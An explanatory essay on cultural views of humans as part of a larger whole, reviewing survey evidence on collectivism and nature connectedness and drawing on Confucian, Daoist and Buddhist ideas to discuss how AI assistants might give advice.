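# Cultural views of humans as part of a larger whole, and what they mean for AI ethics

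## What does it mean to see humans as part of a larger whole?

Some cultures and traditions describe a person chiefly as a separate individual with their own aims and rights. Others describe a person first of all as a member of a family or a people, as one living thing among many, or as part of an order that also includes ancestors, spirits and sometimes the things people make. Anthropologists, psychologists and philosophers have long written about these differences, mostly without machines in mind. The differences now also matter to companies that build AI systems, because people ask those systems about marriages, jobs, inheritances and land. A useful answer has to assume something about the person asking, such as whether they are choosing as a lone individual, as a sister or as an inhabitant of a river valley.

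A holistic worldview is the belief that humans are parts of a larger whole, such as a community, nature or the cosmos. The term is convenient but too wide, since it covers at least four claims:

- the psychological claim: I experience myself as connected to other people or to my surroundings;
- the social claim: a community forms its members into the persons they are;
- the cosmological claim: humans are one part of nature, or of some wider order;
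- the moral claim: the whole, or its other parts, has claims on us.

A person can hold any one of these views and reject the rest, though writers often conflate them. Evidence for one is not evidence for another. For example, a survey about closeness to relatives does not show whether the respondents think a river has rights.

### Selves and communities

The usual terms for the psychological claim come from Markus and Kitayama's *Culture and the Self* (1991). Someone with an independent self sees themselves as separate from other people and their surroundings, and acts from inner goals, preferences and abilities. Someone with an interdependent self sees themselves as bound to other people and their surroundings, and adjusts to them. Markus and Kitayama illustrate the difference with an imagined lunch. An American host asks a friend what he wants in his sandwich, and the friend says turkey,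 because both assume that a guest has preferences and ought to state them. A Japanese guest might have no ready answer. On the interdependent model, the host should already have noticed what the guest likes and should make it without asking. Adjusting to others takes a good deal of self-control over wishes and feelings that might disturb the relationship, so it doesn't imply a weak will.

Markus and Kitayama offered these as general tendencies of whole populations. They allowed that the independent model might fit White, middle-class American men better than other Americans, and they cited Quakers and small rural towns as American communities that value interdependence. Even so, in a 1999 review, *Culture and self*, Matsumoto concluded that the evidence severely challenged their theory as an explanation of national differences. The definitions are usable however that dispute is resolved,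 because they can describe two ways of seeing oneself without specifying which countries favour which.

Collectivism means giving a group's ties, duties or goals priority over those of the individual when the two conflict. A person can do this whether or not they feel part of the group. A conscript may put his country's goals ahead of his own while feeling entirely separate from the men around him and wishing he were at home. Often, though, people who put the group first also feel part of it. *Culture and Systems of Thought* (Nisbett, Peng and colleagues, 2001) describes the ancient Chinese as feeling part of a close-knit family or village and expecting the group to guide what each member did.

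A strong sense of connection can also be limited to one's own group. Markus and Kitayama warn against romanticising people with an interdependent self as attuned to everybody's needs. Such people attend mainly to relatives, colleagues and others who share a common fate, and they usually treat outsiders quite differently. Having an interdependent self therefore doesn't imply concern for humanity in general, or for other animals.

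The social claim is about how persons come to exist, regardless of what they feel. Philosophers use the term relational personhood for the claim that someone is, or becomes, a person through relations with others. Hardly anyone denies the weaker, causal version, which is that without other people no child would learn to speak, keep a promise or feel shame. The stronger version is that relations are part of what being a person consists in, so a human being cut off from all of them would be less of a person, or not a person at all. Markus and Kitayama report views of this kind from theorists of Japanese culture, including the anthropologist Lebra, who holds that the Japanese are most fully human in the company of others.

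The social claim may be true of people who would reject it. Markus and Kitayama mention theorists who think that relationships create and constrain all people, including Americans. If those theorists are right, a man who calls himself self-made is wrong about himself, and he probably learned to think that way from his parents and teachers. Conversely, a woman may constantly feel bound up with her family and still believe that she would have been the same person in a different one.

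### Nature and wider orders

In one short passage, Markus and Kitayama make a cosmological, a psychological and a social claim. They link the interdependent self to philosophies in which a person is made of the same substance as the rest of nature, infer from this a closer relation between self and other, and then describe people as parts that nobody can fully understand outside the social whole. Some traditions may well connect all three claims, but a reader needs to see that connection in a tradition's own texts before relying on it.

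The cosmological claim alone does not settle how people should treat nature. *For They Do Not Agree In Nature* (2013), an article comparing the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza with modern environmental thought, explains that he held a version of this claim, in which humans fall under the same general laws as animals and lifeless objects and are neither special nor more important than anything else in nature. A person could accept this and conclude nothing about how to treat a river, or could even use it to defend a dam, on the grounds that beavers build dams and humans are as natural as beavers. Getting from "we are part of the river system" to "we owe the river something" requires another premise, for instance that members of a system have duties to whatever sustains them. Most of the disagreement is about premises of that sort.

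Many religions place humans within a created or sacred cosmos but rank them above other species, as Anderson, Athayde and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conceptualizing the diverse values of nature and their contributions to people*. A view is anthropocentric if it gives moral weight only or mainly to humans, and ecocentric if it gives moral weight to ecosystems or to nature as a whole. Anderson and colleagues also distinguish strong from weak anthropocentrism. The strong form puts people above other species. For example, a farmer might justify using pesticides because they increase the crop, whatever they do to other creatures. The weak form still starts from human values but recognises how far people depend on their relations with the rest of nature.

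The word "nature" tends to hide the difference between giving moral weight to the whole and giving it to each of its parts. These two views can lead to opposite decisions. If deer are stripping a forest, someone who cares about the ecosystem may want to shoot some of them, while someone who thinks each animal matters for itself may object.

The moral claim does not depend on the cosmological one either. Anderson and colleagues write that worldviews that began in Western societies dominate international conservation, and that these often treat humans and nature as separate, with protected areas as one result. A warden who keeps people out of a reserve may give its animals great moral weight because she thinks of them as a world apart from ours.

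Collectivism and moral concern for nature don't always go together, as two invented examples show. In a fishing village, households pool their boats, share the catch by need and expect the young to stay and work for the common fund. They regard the river as a source of fish and a place to dump waste, and would poison its upper reaches if that raised the catch below. The village is collectivist and strongly anthropocentric. Elsewhere, a man lives alone, consults nobody, resents his relatives' claims on him, and spends his savings on removing a weir because he believes the salmon have a right to pass. He is an individualist with a moral concern for nature, and if that concern extends from the salmon to the river system itself, he is also ecocentric.

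Holistic thinking differs from a holistic worldview. Nisbett and colleagues define holistic thinking as a habit of attending to the whole field and explaining events by the relations within it, whereas analytic thinking detaches an object from its context and explains its behavior by its own attributes and category. For example, Aristotle explained a stone's fall by a property of the stone, "gravity", while Chinese thinkers, on their account, looked to a field of forces and so understood the tides. A person can think holistically without believing that the tide is kin or deserves respect. Holistic thinking also didn't stop people from reshaping rivers, since the same article credits the ancient Chinese with irrigation systems and canal locks. Nisbett and colleagues do think that social life shapes cognition and that close-knit societies encourage attention to context, but this is a causal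 hypothesis that needs its own evidence. *Dimensions of Holistic Thinking* likewise separates research on how people see themselves in relation to others from research on how they judge nonsocial things.

### Four ways of living with a river

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), a body in which governments commission and approve scientific assessments, offers a finer vocabulary for people's relations to nature. Its assessment of the values of nature sorts them into living from, with, in and as nature. *Summary for policymakers of the methodological assessment* (Pascual, Balvanera and colleagues, 2022) explains all four using the example of a river. Anderson and colleagues, who wrote the chapter behind that part of the summary, match each relation to a type of worldview.

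| Perspective | Why the river matters | Worldview that goes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Living from nature | It provides fish to eat | Anthropocentric, strong or weak |
| Living with nature | Its fish have a right to thrive whatever people need | Ecocentric, or centred on living things |
| Living in nature | Its landscape gives people a sense of place and identity | Weakly anthropocentric |
| Living as nature | It is sacred, or a member of the family | Ecocentric, or centred on relationships with no single centre |

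Living as nature comes closest to what most people mean by being part of a larger whole, and it usually combines the cosmological claim with feelings of kinship and obligation. It has both Indigenous and Western forms. Anderson and colleagues name deep ecology, a movement in philosophy that values non-human life regardless of its usefulness, and the land ethic of the American forester Aldo Leopold, who counted soils, waters, plants and animals as members of the community. It is also the perspective that researchers write about least. Of 499 documents on environmental values that Anderson and colleagues coded, 61 per cent expressed living from nature and 9 per cent living as nature, though publication counts don't reliably show what people believe.

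One person can hold several of the four perspectives, so they don't divide people, let alone cultures, into four kinds. In 144 filmed interviews about the sea with people in British coastal communities, more than half expressed at least three of the perspectives, and which ones came up depended heavily on the policy question behind the interview. Two neighbours in one farming district may also differ, with one seeing the land mainly as an input to the crop and the other feeling tied to that particular place. Pascual and colleagues decline to rank the perspectives. Anderson and colleagues think each can cause its own problems. Too much emphasis on living from nature leads to overuse, attachment to a place can become a reason for keeping other people out, and talk of oneness with nature can leave out people's need for food and income.

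### How values enter a language model

Developers first train a language model, the kind of AI system behind chat assistants, on an enormous body of writing. The model predicts the next word or part of a word in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Nobody specifies values at this stage, but the writing contains many. If most of the advice in it tells readers to follow their own hearts, the model becomes more likely to give similar advice. Human raters then compare alternative answers, and developers train the model towards the kind they prefer, which brings in the raters' own judgement and whatever guidelines the company gave them. Some developers also write out principles, use a model to criticise or grade answers against them, and train on the results. Finally, the business running the assistant places instructions ahead of the conversation,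 and users can add their own requests, neither of which changes the model's internal numbers. "Values" here means steady tendencies in what the model recommends and which reasons it offers, whether or not the model cares about them. Researchers use the term value alignment for the work of choosing values for an AI system and making it act on them.

### An invented case: the riverside land

In a hypothetical case, a woman and her siblings have inherited land beside a river, and each owns a share. A developer who wants to build a data centre there has offered to buy hers, but her siblings object. She describes the situation to a chat assistant and asks whether to sell.

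Without any of the four claims, an assistant could still discuss the price, the tax, whether the law lets her sell a share alone, and what she needs the money for. With the psychological claim, it would also ask whether she feels her siblings' distress as partly her own. If she does, the quarrel is one of the ways the sale would hurt her, and an estimate of her interests that leaves it out is wrong even by her own standards. If she doesn't, this consideration does not apply.

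Under the social claim, her family made her who she is, however she feels about it today. Her place as a sister and daughter would matter, as would what her parents meant the land to be for and whether one heir should decide before the others have talked it through.

The cosmological claim provides facts about what the plot belongs to. The plot is a stretch of bank in a river system. There are neighbours downstream, the river floods in some winters, fish pass through, and a data centre may draw water for cooling. A family that counts ancestors or spirits among the inhabitants of the place would add them to this list.

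If the moral claim is true, some of those facts are moral reasons. The river, its fish or the family as a whole might then have a claim that weighs against the sale, even if the price is fair and no individual human ends up worse off. That claim would not necessarily favour the siblings, who may be objecting because they want to build holiday houses on the bank themselves.

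## How much do cultures differ in this view?

A chat assistant could ask the woman with the riverside land fewer questions if its designers had it guess her outlook from her country. That would work only if outlooks differed a lot between countries and little within them. Psychologists have gathered evidence on both points. Most of it concerns the psychological claim, which is about how closely people feel bound to others or to nature, and some concerns the duties people accept towards their groups. None of it can settle whether the social, cosmological or moral claims are true.

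### Independent and interdependent selves

Markus and Kitayama expected to find the independent self most clearly in the United States and in many Western European cultures. They placed the interdependent self in Japan and other Asian cultures, and also in African, Latin American and many southern European ones. They assumed that people everywhere probably know themselves as a body separate from other bodies, and have dreams and thoughts that nobody else can observe. In their account, cultures differ in how much these private experiences influence what a person does.

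*Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism* (Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier, 2002) tested the American side of this picture. It pooled 83 studies that used questionnaires to compare North Americans with people in other countries, or White Americans with other American ethnic groups. In these questionnaires, individualism mainly meant valuing personal independence, and collectivism mainly meant feeling a duty to one's own groups. The paper reports each difference as *d*, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. It calls a *d* below 0.4 small and one above 0.7 large.

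On the whole, Americans were more individualist and less collectivist than people elsewhere, but not every country fit this pattern. Mainland Chinese respondents were clearly more collectivist than Americans (0.66), and Taiwanese respondents even more so (1.06). Koreans did not differ reliably from Americans, and the Japanese were very slightly less collectivist (0.06). Americans were more individualist than the Japanese, but only by 0.25, while Puerto Ricans were more individualist than Americans by 0.31. The results don't support the idea of a single Western culture either. Europe as a whole was more collectivist than the United States by about the same margin as Asia was, although Germans and Poles, the only two European peoples with more than one study each, did not differ reliably from Americans.

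The Japanese result is awkward because much of the research on the interdependent self relies on comparisons with Japan. The questionnaires are part of the problem. Americans scored 0.49 above the Japanese on individualism when the measure included questions about being unique, but 0.66 below them when it did not. Similarly, Korean respondents scored above Americans on collectivism when researchers asked about relatedness to others, and below them when they did not. If dropping a few questions can reverse a result, the questionnaire is probably measuring several things at once, with Americans higher on some and lower on others. In *Using Individualism and Collectivism to Compare Cultures*, a comment on the meta-analysis, Fiske (2002) took such reversals as a challenge to the validity of the two concepts themselves.

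The samples may also hide real differences. Most participants were undergraduates, who tend to be better off than other people, and better-off people tend to be more individualist. In the two studies that compared adults outside universities, the gap in individualism between Americans and the Japanese was 0.44, compared with 0.23 among students. There were only two such studies, and the statistical evidence that the gap is larger outside universities is weak. Still, surveys of students are not good evidence that Japanese and American farmers or shopkeepers are much alike.

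*Beyond the 'east–west' dichotomy* (Vignoles, Owe and colleagues, 2016) replaced the single scale from independent to interdependent with seven dimensions. *Beyond East and West Differences*, a textbook account of the project from Maricopa Community Colleges, reports that the data came from more than 7,000 adults in 55 cultural groups across 33 countries, and that the dimensions include difference from others, connection, self-direction, self-reliance, consistency and self-expression. On a single scale, a woman who supports herself, takes nobody's advice and calls her mother every evening would fall somewhere in the middle, along with people quite unlike her. On separate dimensions, she can score high on self-reliance, self-direction and connection.

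Vignoles and colleagues found that cultural groups stress different ways of being both independent and interdependent. A group's emphasis depends on its religious heritage and its country's economic development, as well as on individualism and collectivism. This fits the Japanese and Korean results better than the original map does. It also means an adviser would need to find out separately whether the owner of the riverside plot feels close to her siblings and whether she is willing to let them decide for her.

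### Attention and explanation

Holistic thinking, or attending to context and relations, seems to vary more than self-descriptions do. Oyserman and colleagues also reviewed 170 studies on the supposed psychological effects of individualism and collectivism. They found moderate effects on how people describe themselves and relate to others, and large effects on cognitive style and attribution (how people explain behavior). For example, if a driver shouts at a cyclist, one observer might decide that the driver is bad-tempered, while another might wonder whether he is rushing to the hospital. The theory predicts that the first kind of explanation is more common in individualist cultures and the second in collectivist ones.

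It is less clear that collectivism produces the difference. Nisbett and colleagues suspect that close-knit social life trains people to watch their surroundings. If so, peoples who differ in attention should also differ in collectivism. But in the typical study, researchers compare two groups of students, find that they explain events differently, and attribute this to collectivism without measuring it. Researchers on attribution have often chosen Koreans for the comparison, yet questionnaires have not shown Koreans to be more collectivist than Americans. The questionnaires may miss whatever in Korean social life trains attention, or the cause may be something else, such as schooling or language. Until someone can distinguish between these explanations, a difference in attention is poor evidence about how people see themselves.

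### Feelings about nature

In 1961, the American social scientists Florence Kluckhohn and Fred Strodtbeck proposed that every society has to answer the same few questions, including how humans relate to nature. People may see themselves as subject to nature, in harmony with it or masters of it. The two researchers thought that people in every society know all the possible answers, but that cultures differ in which they prefer. They profiled five neighbouring cultural groups in the southwestern United States.

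Later psychologists have mostly asked the narrower question of how connected to nature people feel. *Macro-level determinants of nature connectedness* (Richardson, Lengieza and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of 56,968 people in 65 countries, carried out between November 2020 and February 2022. Respondents rated statements from the Connectedness to Nature Scale, a standard questionnaire about feeling at one with the natural world. Seven of its fourteen statements passed statistical checks. The researchers dropped countries with unreliable answers or missing background data, which left 61.

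With the United Kingdom set at zero, Nepal had the highest score (1.39), followed by Iran, South Africa, Bangladesh and Nigeria. Spain had the lowest (−0.61). Japan, which writers often describe as at one with nature, had the second lowest (−0.39). China and India were in the middle of the ranking, above the United States but well below France, Bulgaria and Croatia. South Korea was slightly below the United States.

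The table lists the twelve countries that have both a score on this scale and at least two of the pooled comparisons of collectivism with North America. A positive figure in the middle column means people in that country were more collectivist than the North Americans. The figures for Poland, South Korea, Australia and Germany are too small to distinguish from chance.

| Country | Collectivism compared with North Americans (*d*), from Oyserman and colleagues | Nature connectedness (UK = 0, US = 0.24), from Richardson and colleagues |
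|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1.06 | 0.76 |
| Israel | 1.00 | −0.30 |
| Nigeria | 0.96 | 1.11 |
| China | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| India | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Indonesia | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Brazil | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Poland | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| South Korea | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Australia | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| Japan | −0.06 | −0.39 |
| Germany | −0.07 | −0.08 |

The two columns agree loosely. Most of the clearly collectivist countries also score above the United States on nature, and Japan is low on both. But Israel has one of the highest scores for collectivism and one of the lowest for nature, so a country's score in one column is not a safe guide to its score in the other. The table covers only twelve countries, and the two sets of surveys were taken some two decades or more apart, so it cannot show that either tendency causes the other.

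The ranking calls for some caution. The samples were not representative of their countries, and the average respondent was 33 years old. Checks on the translated questionnaire also suggested that its statements were only partly comparable across languages. The wide gap between Nepal and Spain is probably real despite these problems, but the 0.05 gap between India and China is too small to be meaningful.

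Richardson and colleagues then looked for features of countries that went with high or low scores. Among economic and environmental measures, an index of how easy it is to do business had the strongest correlation, at −0.54 (−1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is none). Countries with more internet use, city living, income and older people also tended to score lower, and those with more biodiversity somewhat higher. When the researchers analysed these measures together, only ease of doing business and the share of people in cities still reliably predicted scores. Countries also scored higher where more people believed in God and heaven and thought religion important, and where more people agreed that "we depend too much on science and not enough on faith". A model built on values accounted for about 68 per cent of the differences between countries, against 30 per cent for the economic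 and environmental model, but it fitted eight predictors to only 37 countries, which makes a good fit easier to get.

These correlations don't show what causes what, as Richardson and colleagues acknowledge. Economic growth may weaken people's ties to nature, or people with strong ties may care less about growth. Wealth, urbanisation and religion still predict a country's ranking better than whether it is Eastern or Western. Iran, South Africa and Nepal, for example, rank next to each other but share no philosophical tradition that would explain it.

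Western countries also differ among themselves. *Country-level factors in a failing relationship with nature* (Richardson, Hamlin and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey in 18 countries that asked people to choose among seven pairs of circles, labelled self and nature, that overlapped to different degrees. People in English-speaking former British colonies felt less connected to nature than southern and eastern Europeans or people in the Nordic countries. The 61-country figures mostly fit this pattern, with France, Greece, Portugal and Italy all scoring above Britain and the United States, though Spain is a puzzling exception.

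### From feeling to conduct

Many writers expect people who see themselves as part of nature to look after it, and the evidence supports this better for individuals than for cultures. Individuals who feel more connected to nature tend to do more to protect it, but between countries the relation can be reversed. In the 61-country data, countries with higher connection scores tended to have a larger share of people who put economic growth and jobs ahead of the environment (a correlation of 0.31). The scores were almost unrelated to membership of environmental organisations. Richardson and colleagues attribute this to differences in wealth. People in a poor country can feel close to a forest and still want it logged because they need the wages.

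A small study in Kenya casts doubt on the earlier assumption that people who live traditionally feel closer to nature. Marczak and Sorokowski (2018), in *Emotional Connectedness to Nature Is Meaningfully Related to Modernization*, surveyed 99 Meru people in central Kenya. Thirty-one were herders in a remote bush settlement, 34 lived in farming villages and 34 in market towns. They reworked the Connectedness to Nature Scale with four Meru advisers and had it translated. The researchers expected modern life to weaken the bond with nature.

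Town-dwellers had much more positive feelings towards nature than the herders (*d* = 1.06) or the villagers (*d* = 0.77), though feelings were positive overall, averaging 4.05 out of 5. People who visited town often also scored higher. Marczak and Sorokowski suggest that the herders associate nature with snakes, scorpions, dry wells and scarce firewood, while people in town can associate it with days off and visits to relatives in the country. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited whoever was available. They also warn that the questionnaire is based on a Western idea of "nature" as one thing to which a person might feel attached. A herder may know the name and use of every nearby plant without having any feelings about nature in general.

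Marczak and Sorokowski measured people's feelings, not how they treated the land. They report that earlier researchers disagree about how much beliefs protect the land. Some credit them with a real effect, as in the Garhwal Himalaya in India, where people have kept sacred sites intact for centuries. Others reply that societies without industry do little damage mainly because they are small, lack machinery and have no outside buyers. Both explanations predict a healthy forest as long as those conditions last. They predict different outcomes once a community acquires chainsaws and a road to market, so studying communities at that point would help show how much the beliefs had protected the forest.

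Ecuador's constitution was the first to include the rights of nature and *Buen Vivir*, an Indigenous idea of living well in harmony with nature and other people. *Nature Relatedness and Environmental Concern of Young People in Ecuador and Germany* (Dornhoff, Sothmann and colleagues, 2019) found that 451 teenage pupils in and around the Ecuadorian city of Cuenca scored higher for closeness to nature than 2,173 in north-west Germany, though the Ecuadorians all attended private schools and may not resemble the rest of the country. Yet Ecuador's forests are shrinking, and Dornhoff and colleagues report that economic interests obstruct new conservation measures. The constitution may still have helped, since they note that the argument over the rights of nature made people more aware of environmental problems, and nobody knows how much forest Ecuador would have lost without the constitutional provisions.

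A sense of duty to the group may affect how people act, separately from how they feel about nature. *Environmental Engagement and Cultural Value* (Jia and Krettenauer, 2019) summarises three studies of Chinese college students by Xiang and colleagues, which found that the more individualist students were more likely to do nothing about climate change. A collectivist who cares little for nature still has a reason to act, because floods will harm other people. Jia and Krettenauer add that very little research has examined how culture affects what people do for the environment. There is not yet enough evidence to say that a society with a holistic worldview will treat its surroundings better than one without.

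### The charge of essentialism

Describing cultures as holistic or individualist can be criticised as essentialist, which means treating a culture as if it had one fixed character that all its members share. The criticism is fair for much popular writing and some scholarly writing. Evidence about differences within countries, change over time and the history of Western thought supports it.

Differences within countries are large, and they are not always the ones people expect. In the American comparisons that Oyserman and colleagues pooled, White Americans were not more individualist than African Americans or Latinos. The Chinese students who differed over the climate were living in the same country at the same time. The factors that distinguish people within a country may also be similar across countries. Dornhoff and colleagues asked pupils in Ecuador and Germany about their values, using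 psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which groups care for other people and for all living things as "self-transcendence". In both countries, pupils who gave more weight to those values felt closer to nature, and so did those who spent more time outdoors. On this measure, a German pupil who spends weekends in the woods may have more in common with a similar pupil in Ecuador than with a classmate.

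Views also change over time within a culture. Markus and Kitayama acknowledged that the independent self might be largely a product of late industrial capitalism, which would make it recent even in America. Kesebir and Kesebir, cited in a 2022 article by Richardson and colleagues, found that words for nature became rarer in popular culture during the twentieth century. New technologies explained the decline better than the growth of cities did. This shift in vocabulary is only indirect evidence of what people felt, but it suggests that a culture's view of nature can change.

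Western thought has always included people who saw humans as parts of something larger. Besides Spinoza and Leopold, they include the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess, who named the deep ecology movement. Western writing on belonging to a community is equally old. In 1790 the statesman Edmund Burke feared that society would crumble into "the dust and powder of individuality" if individual rights came first. A century later the sociologist Ferdinand Tönnies contrasted the close communities of small villages with the looser associations of cities, and Max Weber contrasted self-reliant Protestants with collective-minded Catholics. These writers, whom Oyserman and colleagues place at the start of the research on individualism, described a contrast within Europe much like the one drawn between East and West.

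The Western holists show that people raised in Western cultures can see humans as part of a larger whole without leaving those cultures. Likewise, people in Taipei or Lagos can be individualists without leaving theirs. But we can't infer what most Europeans believed from a handful of philosophers, or what most Chinese farmers believed from a quotation by a sage.

The charge of stereotyping is fair against a sentence such as "the Japanese see themselves as part of nature", which is about everyone and is doubtful even as an average. But some averages do differ between cultures. Taiwanese respondents reported much more duty to their groups than American respondents did, and Nepalis reported more connection to nature than Spaniards did. Anyone who ignored these differences for fear of stereotyping would probably assume that everyone shares the outlook most familiar to them.

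### From averages to persons

The size of a difference between two groups determines how well their averages predict individual scores. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal spread, *d* can be converted into the chance that a random person from one group scores higher than a random person from the other. For collectivism in Taiwan and the United States, where *d* is 1.06, the Taiwanese person would score higher about 77 times in 100. The figure is about 68 for collectivism in China and the United States, and 57 for individualism in the United States and Japan, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ. Even for the widest of these gaps, a guess based on the group averages would be wrong for nearly one pair in four.

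Relationships between averages are even riskier to generalize from. Richardson and colleagues warn that a pattern found between countries may not hold between individuals, and the Kenyan study gives an example. Across 61 countries, connection to nature was weaker where more people lived in cities, but among the Meru, people in towns felt more connected than herders did.

Averages are still useful for decisions about many people. A company testing an assistant in Taiwan has good reason to expect more users there than in Ohio to bring up family duties, and to check that the assistant handles the subject well. The average is much less useful for the woman deciding about her land. She may have moved abroad at twenty because she could not stand her family's expectations, or she may be the only sibling who still visits the graves. Two sentences from her about her brothers and sisters would be better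 evidence than her nationality.

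## What do Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist ideas imply for AI?

Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist writers have defended the view that people are part of a larger whole for more than two thousand years, and some philosophers now use their texts to build an ethics of technology. Getting from a claim about persons or the cosmos to a choice about a machine usually takes a further premise, just as it does to get from being part of a river system to owing the river something. People who share the doctrine may disagree about that premise.

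### Heaven and humanity as one

The Confucian phrase *tian ren he yi* means, roughly word for word, "heaven and humans join as one," though "heaven" is a loose translation of *tian*. Hamilton College's *What is 'Tian ren he yi' (天人合一)?* lists five senses of *tian* that the twentieth-century philosopher Feng Youlan distinguished: the physical sky, a divine emperor, fate, nature, and the moral order of the universe. Only some of these concern rivers and forests. Unity with a divine emperor might call for obedience, and unity with fate for resignation.

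In *Dao, Harmony and Personhood*, Pak-Hang Wong (2011) describes a Confucian view that he hopes most Confucians could share. In this view, heaven is the source of all value and orders the universe by a principle called the Dao, or Way. Heaven gives humans their nature, and they follow the Way by cultivating that nature. They learn what the Way requires by studying human affairs, since Confucius advised starting with what is below to understand what is above. Humans therefore belong to a larger order, but on Wong's reading they are also at its centre, because only they can put heaven's values into practice.

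The best-known expression of kinship with the rest of the world is the *Western Inscription*, a short text that the eleventh-century philosopher Zhang Zai put up on the west wall of his study. It begins by naming heaven as father and earth as mother, and continues, in the translation that Tu (2001) quotes, "All people are my brothers and sisters, and all things are my companions." Even here the kinship comes in degrees, since people are siblings and other things are companions. Mencius, the most influential Confucian after Confucius, had already ranked affection for parents first, humaneness towards people in general second, and care for things third.

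Wang Yangming, writing in the early sixteenth century, took both the kinship and the ranking further. He thought that a humane person feels regret on seeing even tiles and stones smashed, and so forms one body with them. Because tiles are manufactured, this is one of the few classical passages that extend fellow feeling to artefacts. Wang's point concerns the humane person's heart and doesn't require spirits in the tiles, unlike the animism that writers often link to Japanese robots. But he also held that if there is only enough rice to save either a parent or a stranger, the parent should have it. Arguing from "we form one body with all things" to "a machine deserves the same concern as a person" would therefore require a premise about equality that Wang rejected.

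Modern writers often present the unity of heaven and humanity as an ecological teaching. Tu describes an "ecological turn" in which three twentieth-century thinkers, Feng Youlan, Qian Mu and Tang Junyi, returned to older Confucian texts for spiritual resources. Ji Xianlin, a respected senior scholar in China, went much further in the 1990s. He claimed that Western thinking leads people to attack nature while Eastern thinking leads them to befriend it, and that humanity would survive only by adopting the Eastern way.

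In his lecture *Heaven and Man from a cross-cultural perspective*, Zhang Longxi (2010) argued that this gets the tradition wrong. His main evidence is Dong Zhongshu, the second-century BCE scholar who did most to make Confucianism the official doctrine of the Chinese state. Dong matched the body's 12 large joints to the months and its 366 small ones to the days of the year. He used such correspondences to justify a chain of command in which the emperor takes orders from heaven, nobles from the emperor, sons from fathers and wives from husbands. He saw natural disasters as heaven's warnings about defects in the government. Dong also ranked humans far above other creatures, partly because they alone stand upright. Zhang adds that Plato and later European writers drew similar parallels between the body and the cosmos, so the idea isn't uniquely Chinese.

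Dong's writings refute Ji's picture of a whole civilisation at peace with nature. The ecological reading still has old roots, because Zhang Zai and Wang Yangming wrote about fellow feeling with other things centuries ago, but its use as an environmental programme and as a contrast with the West is recent. If the family with the riverside land cited *tian ren he yi* against the data centre, they would be siding with Zhang Zai over Dong, and would still have to explain why companionship with a river forbids this particular building.

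### Judging a machine by what it does to roles

Confucian philosophers who write about technology rely more on roles than on heaven. Wong describes a strong form of relational personhood, in which human beings are born with the potential to be persons and become persons by relating properly to others, first of all in the family. Each relationship, such as that between parent and child or between friends, has its own duties and manners. Someone who stops carrying out these duties can stop being a person, and Wong says that in the Confucian view a parent who gives a child too little love and guidance is "merely a beast".

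Wong and Wang's 2021 collection *Harmonious Technology* centers on the inference that if people become persons through their roles, and technologies make them easier or harder to carry out, then we should judge a technology partly by its effects on those roles. Its *Epilogue* (2021) describes the aim as harmonious technology and harmonious ways of using it. The chapter *Dao, Harmony, and Personhood* (2021), a later version of Wong's article, stresses everyday practice and treats harmony as something people keep adjusting. A Confucian regulator would therefore want to reassess a chatbot after families had used it for a year.

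Wong's own example is online friendship. He would start from what friends owe each other and ask whether a given medium helps them provide it, whereas other philosophers had asked whether the internet meets the preconditions for real friendship. He also mentions a robot that lets a distant grandparent be present in a grandchild's room, which could extend what the grandparent can do as a grandparent.

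An invented case shows how a Confucian test differs from others. A man has an assistant write and send a warm message to his widowed mother every morning. He has told her how it works, she enjoys the messages, and nobody misuses her data. A review for harm, deception and privacy would find little wrong. A Confucian would ask how the arrangement affects him as a son, because part of his duty was to think about her each day, and he has handed that part to the assistant. In *Why Confucianism Matters in Ethics of Technology*, Wong adds that ritual (*li*) forms people as well as communicating. Writing the daily message himself would tell his mother that he cared and also help make him a more caring son. If the assistant instead reminded him to ring her, and that she had been worried about her knee, he would still do the work of caring for her himself.

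The inference holds only if the duties are worth preserving. A washing machine disrupts the role of a daughter-in-law who spends two days a week on the family's laundry, and she may welcome that. Wong recognises that technologies change roles as well as helping people to fill them, and he says the inquiry must include evaluating those changes. But to do that we need a standard, independent of the role itself, for telling a good role from a bad one.

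Wong also allows, in a footnote, that a technology might occupy a social role. Under the Confucian doctrine of the rectification of names, whoever holds a title should act as that title requires. If a company sells an AI "friend" that passes private conversations to advertisers, then either the AI's conduct or its name has to change. To say that the machine itself has duties, we would have to assume that a role can bind something that may not understand it. Without that assumption, the duties fall on the company that chose the name.

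Confucian ethics also suggests that an assistant should fit its advice to the person. Two students once asked Confucius whether to act immediately on what they had learned. He told Zilu to consult his father and elder brothers first, and told Ranyou to go ahead. When a third student asked why the answers differed, Confucius explained that Ranyou was timid and needed encouragement, while Zilu was overeager and needed restraint. An assistant that followed this example might tell one heir to talk to her siblings before selling inherited property and tell another to stop waiting for their permission. Tailoring advice in this way risks flattery, but Confucius avoided it by giving each student the answer that went against the student's inclination. The method works only if the adviser knows the person well, and Confucius had taught these men for years.

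### Does harmony silence dissent?

Critics of Confucian ethics often say that harmony is a polite word for obedience. If they are right, an AI system that promotes harmony would help bosses, fathers and governments keep people quiet.

The standard reply comes from *Analects* 13.23, where Confucius says that the gentleman practises harmony (*he*) rather than sameness or mere agreement (*tong*), while the petty person does the opposite. Wong, following the philosopher Kam-por Yu, explains that harmony requires different things to complement one another without any dominating, as in cooking or music. It is neither complete agreement nor unprincipled compromise. The classic example is in the *Zuo Tradition*, an ancient chronicle. When a duke is pleased with a courtier who always agrees with him, his minister Yan Ying compares this to seasoning water with more water. Yan Ying says that when a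 ruler approves of a plan, a good minister points out what is wrong with it.

By this definition, a chatbot that tells users whatever they want to hear is an example of *tong*. If an assistant's position is enough like a minister's for the comparison to hold, a designer who took *he* seriously would want the assistant to object when it has good reason to, which is close to the opposite of what the critics fear.

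The distinction is harder to apply in practice. A society in search of harmony needs someone to judge when the balance is right, as a soup needs a cook to decide how salty it should be, and the person with the most power usually gets to judge. After the Chinese government made a "harmonious society" one of its goals in the 2000s, censors enforced sameness (*tong*) in the name of harmony (*he*), and internet users soon began to say that deleted posts had been "harmonised".

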